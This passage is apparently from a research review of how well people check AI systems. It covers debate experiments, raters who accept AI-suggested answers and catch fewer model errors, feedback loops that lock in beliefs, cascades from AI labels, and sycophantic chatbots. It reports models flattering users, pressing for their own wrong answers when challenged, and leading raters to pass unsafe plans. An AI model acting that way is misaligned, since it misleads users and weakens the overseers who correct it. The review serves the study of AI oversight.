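The consultant talked people out of right answers about as easily as out of wrong ones, and left them much more confident. With debate, judges who started out wrong were about three times as likely to switch as those who started out right. This is the best evidence in the study that debate gives people information, because a procedure that merely unsettled them would have made both groups equally likely to switch. The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests).

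This accuracy is still modest for questions with two options. With 92 judges, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so judges who have read a debate could do no better than guessing. The group also started below 50%, which left more errors to correct. Judges with a false general belief improved from 20% to 44%, but were still wrong more often than right. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, but no experts in the fields checked them.

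Judges' confidence was somewhat useful for identifying correct verdicts. Across the single-judge debates and the experiments with group discussion, 61.3% of all verdicts after a debate were right, compared with 75% of those in which the judge was at least 85% confident. Only 28% of verdicts reached that level of confidence.

Carro and colleagues' data don't establish their further claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. In their test of this claim, 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 50.6% of the time on the first question before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the second question after it. Because one question may be easier than the other, the researchers compared the 58.4% with the 50% expected from guessing, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 1.0).

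A p-value of 1.0 means that the test found no evidence of transfer, though there may still have been some. The value is so high because it was corrected for multiple tests. A simple uncorrected test gives about 0.14, which is still weak evidence. Carro and colleagues point out that 58.4% is almost the same as the 57.6% from the main debate experiment. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so judges could have lost the whole benefit when the question changed.

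### Several judges, human and artificial

Combining verdicts after a debate seemed to help. In their analysis, Carro and colleagues put judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote weighted by confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). The judges in these groups never met. When other judges discussed a debate for three to ten minutes, their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after). This fits the earlier evidence that social influence can make people's judgments more alike without making them more accurate.

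Debate had mixed effects on AI judges' accuracy. It raised GPT-5.2's from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The "weaker AI models" in the paper's title were weaker than the debater, but they averaged about 80% before reading any debate, well above the people's 57.6% after reading one. Their training data probably included many of the facts, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

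Experiments with panels of AI judges also bear on whether lies are harder to defend. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief and others a false one, then had them discuss a debate in groups of three. Copies in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. This difference may be due to chance, and it reversed when the panel contained different models. Still, the result doesn't support the premise that truth has a natural advantage when judges resemble each other.

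Carro and colleagues report another kind of limit, which Ethan Elasky and colleagues (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. On code and logic tasks, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Carro and colleagues compare this with their own AI judges, so it is evidence about automated supervision rather than about people. The limit makes sense for people too, because a helper that can't tell which answer is right can't do much to help a person find it.

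### When the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the situation that consultancy leaves out. They told 192 participants that a language model was usually but not always correct. Each person answered four questions: two on law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model's own first answer was right on exactly three questions. Participants guessed first, then questioned the model as they liked and answered again, spending about seven minutes on each question.

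Conversations with the model raised participants' accuracy from 55% to 71%. But the model alone was right 75% of the time, a statistically significant difference, so participants would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its first answer.

The totals imply that participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers (38%). They also gave wrong answers to about 103 of the 576 questions that the model had got right (18%).

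In 40 of the 72 corrections, participants drew out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. Their questioning therefore corrected about one in five of the model's errors. In another 20 conversations, the model gave the right answer this time. The other 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, a forbidden outside source or no useful information.

Half the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before their conversations. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would counter *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who expects the model to be right will notice the evidence for its answer and overlook the rest. Reading the arguments reduced the model's influence. The odds a typical participant gave the model's answer grew about threefold during the conversation, compared with about fivefold for those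 who hadn't read the arguments.

Seeing arguments for both sides brought no reliable gain in overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without. The improvement was concentrated in the questions the model had got wrong, where participants who had seen both sides did clearly better. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so it should be repeated before anyone relies on it. The same participants were also worse at judging how likely they were to be right. A possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no measurable difference.

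Looking things up did not stop people from deferring to the model either. In a second study, participants researched the model's longer answers online, and some also had guidance from the same model on how to check its claims. With or without this guidance, participants became more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

An earlier study was more hopeful. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model did better on difficult questions than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, participants who had longer conversations were less likely to be right. They suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy is sensible, but it works only while people know things that the model doesn't.

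### More right answers, fewer corrections

In the comparison by Shi and colleagues, Claude Sonnet and committees of three people were about equally accurate but made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers also studied whether help from AI could bring raters closer to that figure. Their eight sets of questions included whether a chatbot was lying and whether a household robot should refuse a task.

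Two kinds of help were tested. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers with a short reason for each, in random order and with no preference marked. In the other, the question was split into subtasks, and Google's Gemini filled in those it was confident about. From a baseline of 62.5%, total accuracy fell to 61.7% with the list of answers and rose to 64.5% with the subtasks.

Both kinds of help made raters much worse at catching the model's mistakes. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with the list. On questions that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the subtasks. Scaling the Gemini results to 1,000 questions shows how overall accuracy could still rise.

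| Questions | Number | Committees right without help | Committees right with subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini was right | 634 | 493 | 565 |
| Gemini was wrong | 366 | 132 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 645 |

With AI help, the committees correctly answered 72 more of the questions Gemini got right and 52 fewer of those it got wrong, so their total rose by 20. But a developer who already has Gemini's answers gains nothing when people agree with them, and loses 52 of the 132 corrections the committees would have made without help. Someone who always knew whether to believe Gemini or the committees would score 71.4% when the committees had help, down from 76.6% when they didn't.

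The list of answers often contained the right one, but raters passed it over. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one 11% of the time in questions about lying and 16% of the time in questions about which of two replies a user had preferred. They couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so they weren't simply deferring to its first choice. Either Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were more convincing, or the raters and Sonnet were prone to the same mistake.

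One example from the set about preferred replies shows how help can mislead raters with reasonable arguments. A user asked about the harmful effects of music. The two replies made the same four points, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. The user preferred that reply, and all three raters without help chose it. Gemini's subtasks included checking whether the user's message mentioned a film, with the answer "no" filled in and the conclusion that the question about the film was irrelevant. All three raters with this help chose the other reply, as did all three with Sonnet's list. The film had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the raters nor the models could see.

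Help from AI made raters less likely to spot unsafe plans, which matters most where people catch dangers that the AI misses. On a group of clearly described household tasks, raters without help refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet would have accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the raters accepted. Raters' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the subtasks. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, because they had become more willing to accept plans, whether safe or unsafe.

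These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies over about a month, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or care. Each kind of help also came from a different model, so the comparisons can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the model. On two of the eight sets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they helped raters.

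The researchers also report finding and fixing two faults in their data, each large enough to distort the apparent effect of help. Early on, one set had about seven raters per question without help and three with it, which made the group without help look more accurate because larger committees vote more accurately. In another set, software discarded a quarter of the answers from raters without help because of how the answers were formatted. After these repairs, the fall in corrections appeared with both methods and both models, which makes it more credible, but an experiment with random assignment would be better evidence.

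### Evidence or a verdict

The most effective help in these studies gave judges evidence to weigh for themselves. Judges in the early debates saw quotations from a hidden passage, and those in the COVID-19 sessions saw cited sources that an opponent could challenge. Shi and colleagues cite another 2026 study, by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict.

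Judges tended to adopt the conclusions they were shown, whether these came from a single adviser, a list of candidate answers or a set of completed subtasks. This can be reasonable when the system is more accurate than the judge, but the judge's agreement then adds almost nothing to the system's answer.

Questioning a model can expose contradictions, as it did in about 40 of Recchia and colleagues' conversations, but it can also produce further defence of a wrong answer. Steven Randazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, studied management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem and tried to check its advice. When they challenged an answer, the model often responded with more persuasion in its favour. Such a reply isn't independent confirmation, because it comes from the same model as the original answer.

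Broader evidence suggests that pairing people with AI isn't enough to ensure accurate judgments. A 2024 review of 106 experiments, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, and better than either alone when the person was stronger. As AI systems improve, they will be the stronger of the two on more tasks.

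To avoid losing what raters already know, developers can ask for a judgement before showing any advice, as Shi and colleagues suggest, and keep it alongside the later answer. The 132 corrections in the table then remain available, and developers can check whether the advice moved raters towards the truth on questions with known answers. They would still need a way to tell when the first answer is better, and none of the automatic rules that Shi and colleagues tried could do that reliably.

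## Does AI influence on opinion weaken the human check?

A rater who answers before seeing any advice still isn't independent of an AI system if she learned her answer from it earlier. Suppose a chatbot tells her that lilies are safe for cats, when they are poisonous. At work the next month, she marks the same claim as correct. Her rating helps train the chatbot's successor, which repeats the claim to more people.

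AI influence on opinion could weaken the human check on many questions at once. People learn from AI systems and then rate, write and vote under that influence, and developers train the next systems on the results. Because the ratings partly repeat the AI systems' own answers, they are less independent as evidence about those answers than they appear.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this loop with one AI system and a group of users who all want to estimate the same quantity. In each round:

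1. Every user takes a new measurement, with some random error, and adds it to her private estimate.
2. The AI system combines the users' latest overall estimates, giving each a weight of λ₁.
3. Every user combines the AI's previous estimate, with a weight of λ₂, with her private one to get a new overall estimate.

The users don't talk to each other. Each treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence, but that estimate already includes her own earlier one, so she counts her measurements twice. The AI then learns from the inflated result and passes it on to all the users.

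After one trip through the AI, a measurement comes back to the users with a combined weight equal to its original weight multiplied by

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 users and both weights at 0.05, the multiple is 0.25. Each echo of a measurement weighs a quarter as much as the one before, so new measurements soon outweigh the echoes. With both weights at 0.2, the multiple is 4, and after five trips the latest echo weighs 1,024 times as much as the original measurement. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh the echoes, so everyone becomes certain of a value that depends mostly on the earliest errors. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group never reaches the exact truth if the multiple is above 1, which for 100 users happens when both weights are just above 0.1.

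The value the group locks in may be only slightly wrong, because the users' errors in this model are random and the first errors of 100 people largely cancel. The more serious harm is that better evidence can no longer correct a group whose early evidence was poor. Having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in, since people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and AI training on independently checked results, both of which bring in evidence that hasn't passed through the users.

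Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played users with opinions on a topic taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's opinions and sent the summary back. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one end of the scale. But the simulated users received no new evidence, and copies of one model may agree more readily than people do.

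Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety in users' messages that touched on morality, politics or religion. If new versions learn from people and feed the same ideas back to them, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could test. But over the whole year, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

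Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the human data it learned from. Messages can also become less varied without becoming less accurate, as when a community gives up a false belief.

### One label and many votes

Opinions can also stop being independent without any retraining, if many people see the same AI output before they judge. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies social media posts with stories that an AI has labeled true or false. Each user forms a private impression, sees the label and the earlier users' votes, and then votes. An *information cascade* begins when the label and earlier votes outweigh any single user's impression, so that later users vote the same way whatever they privately think.

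Suppose the label wrongly marks a false story as true. If the label is right 60% of the time and true and false stories are equally common, the odds that the story is true start at 0.6/0.4, or 1.5 to 1. Private impressions are right 70% of the time, so each one multiplies or divides those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.

| User | Odds of "true" from the label and earlier votes | Private impression | Odds after adding the impression | Vote |
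|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | False | 0.64 | False |
| 2 | 0.64 | True | 1.50 | True |
| 3 | 1.50 | False | 0.64 | False |
| 4 | 0.64 | False | 0.28 | False |
| 5 | 0.28 | True | 0.64 | False |

User 5 thinks the story is true but votes "false", because the odds are still below 1 after she adds her impression. Everyone after her will also vote "false", whatever their own impression, so a thousand more votes would add no information. In this case the crowd has corrected the label. But if User 1 had thought the story was true, the odds would have risen to 3.5, and everyone after her would have voted "true".

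Now suppose the label is right 85% of the time, so the odds that the story is true start at 5.67. User 1's own judgement is that the story is false, which lowers the odds to 2.43 (5.67/2.33). That is still above 1, so she votes "true", and so does everyone else. An outsider who treated the first ten votes as independent judgements would be 99.98% confident in the story, even though the only evidence behind them is one label that is right 85% of the time.

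Lu and colleagues show that this happens whenever users believe the label is at least as accurate as their own impressions. The crowd then repeats the label's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If users trust the label less than their own impressions, the crowd in this example is right 89% of the time when the label is right and 62% of the time when it is wrong. With a label that is 85% accurate, both crowds are right about 85% of the time overall, but only the crowd that trusts the label less can correct its mistakes. If the label were 95% accurate, the crowd that followed it would do better overall, at 95% against 87%. So as an AI system becomes more accurate, it makes more sense to defer to it, but people's agreement is then weaker evidence that it is right.

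To see how real people behave, Lu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 480 groups of 11 people judged news stories one after another. The label was right 75% of the time, while people's own accuracy in a pilot study was about 51.5%, barely better than guessing. A perfectly calibrated participant would therefore always have followed the label. But the average participant gave it about half the weight of their own impression, and as much weight as 3.5 earlier votes. When participants saw the label before forming an impression, it carried as much weight as about six earlier votes. The researchers estimate that roughly a fifth of participants gave the label at least as much weight as their own impression, which is enough for one such person to start a cascade alone.

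Because participants were reluctant to follow the label, their votes still reflected some of their own judgement, although that judgement was poor. Wrong labels also led groups into error, and their consensus was then right well under half the time. These estimates come from one experiment with one set of news stories, and the same people judged several of the stories.

In the researchers' simulations, showing different users labels from independent AI systems worked well. Where users trusted a strong label too much, the share of its errors that the crowd corrected rose from zero to about 97%. But Kohli's test of nine models showed that real AI systems are far from independent, so labels from several companies would often be wrong about the same stories.

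### More extreme, or better informed?

Whether AI influence does harm depends partly on which way it moves people's opinions. An agreeable chatbot could push users further towards what they already think. Rathje and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that brief conversations with agreeable chatbots made participants' political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged participants had the opposite effect. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbots to the ones that challenged them.

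*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment with 1,083 participants. Some discussed gun control with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about cats and dogs. A later experiment tested facts and praise separately. One-sided facts were the main reason attitudes became more extreme, while praise mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

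Agreement from an AI can also affect how people treat each other. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a *Science* study of 2,405 people, in which one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve a conflict. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI made no difference.

These effects came from chatbots instructed to agree. In Rathje and colleagues' first two experiments, Hedrih reports, some participants talked to an ordinary chatbot with no special instructions, but the conversations covered only four political topics. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with no chatbot on a much wider range of questions. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much tax someone owes.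 They said which way they were leaning, talked to a chatbot or didn't, and then decided.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the arguments it raised supporting the user's leaning, yet it moved people away from their leanings. Without a chatbot, the decisions of people with opposite leanings were about 1.03 standard deviations apart (a measure relative to the normal spread of answers). Talking to the chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would grow.

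Conlon and Schwardmann suggest this happened because the chatbot also raised points users had overlooked. On questions with a right answer, errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations and certainty rose by 0.14. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, 77% of its arguments favoured the user's leaning, and the chatbot no longer had a clear effect on the gap. This version raised certainty more and reduced errors less than the ordinary one, though the difference in errors wasn't always statistically significant.

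The two sets of results are fairly consistent. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the ordinary chatbots in Rathje and colleagues' experiments had no effect on political attitudes, and both studies suggest that one-sided arguments matter more than flattery. But Conlon and Schwardmann also cite an experiment by Batista and Griffiths in which AI use may have strengthened confirmation bias in a puzzle about finding the rule behind a set of numbers. Someone who thinks the rule for 2, 4, 6 is "even numbers" can test 8, 10, 12, learn that it fits, and become more confident, even if the actual rule is only that the numbers increase.

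Chatbots can also reduce false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 Turbo try to talk 2,190 Americans out of a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect persisted two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99% of a sample of the model's claims true. Follow-up experiments suggest that the effect came mostly from the facts the model presented. But in later experiments by Costello and other colleagues, GPT-4o was about as effective when told to promote conspiracy theories as when told to debunk them. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them.

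So AI influence can make people more accurate, but that doesn't make them better at checking the AI. If one chatbot pulls millions of people towards the same answers, they will be right or wrong on the same questions as the chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made smaller errors on average, but the experiment didn't measure whether their remaining errors had become more like the chatbot's.

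### Losing the ability to check

Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that even reliable AI answers can do harm. People take most of what they know on trust. A commuter can reasonably trust a bridge because some engineers understand why its design is safe. Hila thinks a community's knowledge is secure only if people understand the reasons for claims in their own field and keep checking the sources they rely on in other fields. Reliable AI answers remove much of the incentive to do either. If engineers also stop working through the reasons, the answers may stay correct for a while, but fewer people would be able to notice errors.

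Suppose 50 engineers use a formula, and each has a 10% chance of noticing an error in it. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. If 45 of them start asking a chatbot instead of checking the formula themselves, the chance falls to 41%. No single engineer has been careless, because her own check made almost no difference when the other 49 were checking too.

The best reply is that a community doesn't need everyone to check. If it paid 20 engineers to keep checking, they would notice the error 88% of the time, and the other 30 could do something more useful. AI systems can also explain their answers, and Hila accepts that they could increase understanding. Hila's claim that language models only pass on what people have already justified looks weaker since OpenAI released new mathematical results, many with proofs checked in Lean. But the reply works only if somebody pays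 to keep enough people in practice, and the chatbot's reliability makes that expense look unnecessary.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* similarly argues that people who supervise AI agents can become worse at checking them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. A supervisor who approves an agent's actions all day may stop reading them closely. She also does less of the work, so her skill declines.

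A study of doctors suggests that such losses of skill can happen quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI to help find growths. Doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

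Critics reply that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* answers that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks her to authorise actions in a plan already under way. It adds that agents are improving faster than people can adjust. The critics still have a point, because much of the evidence comes from older kinds of automation or from users' own reports. Lost skills may also return with practice, and the paper itself recommends regular work without AI, breaks, and rotation between tasks.

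Organisations would also need to know when supervision is getting worse, and approval rates alone can't show this. If a supervisor used to approve 90% of an agent's actions and now approves 98%, the agent may have improved or she may have stopped looking. Planting errors among the actions she reviews would help to tell which. If she once caught 40 out of 50 planted errors and now catches 20 out of 50, her attention or skill has declined, whether or not the agent has improved.

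### What would show the loop at scale

To demonstrate the whole loop, researchers would have to follow an error from a chatbot to its users, then to their ratings, and then to the next model. The experiments on persuasion and sycophancy cover the first step. They didn't use participants' changed opinions to train another model, so they can't show whether the error comes back stronger.

Qiu and colleagues describe their WildChat analysis as the first real-world evidence of a loop that reinforces users' beliefs, but the analysis can't separate the steps of that loop. They think AI companies are best placed to separate them, because companies can randomly assign users to different versions of a chatbot and follow them for months. Outside researchers could try something similar with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

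A smaller test could cover all three steps. A developer could randomly assign some raters to use a chatbot for a month and others to avoid it, then have both groups rate responses to questions with known answers and train a separate model on each group's ratings. If the model trained on the chatbot users' ratings repeated more of the chatbot's errors than the other model did, the loop would be operating at that scale.

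Developers could also track how closely people's errors match those of AI systems. In Shi and colleagues' data, people's errors matched models' errors less closely than models' errors matched each other. If people's errors moved closer to the models' in repeated studies with the same questions and comparable models, people would be losing the independence that makes their judgement useful as a check, even if their accuracy was improving.
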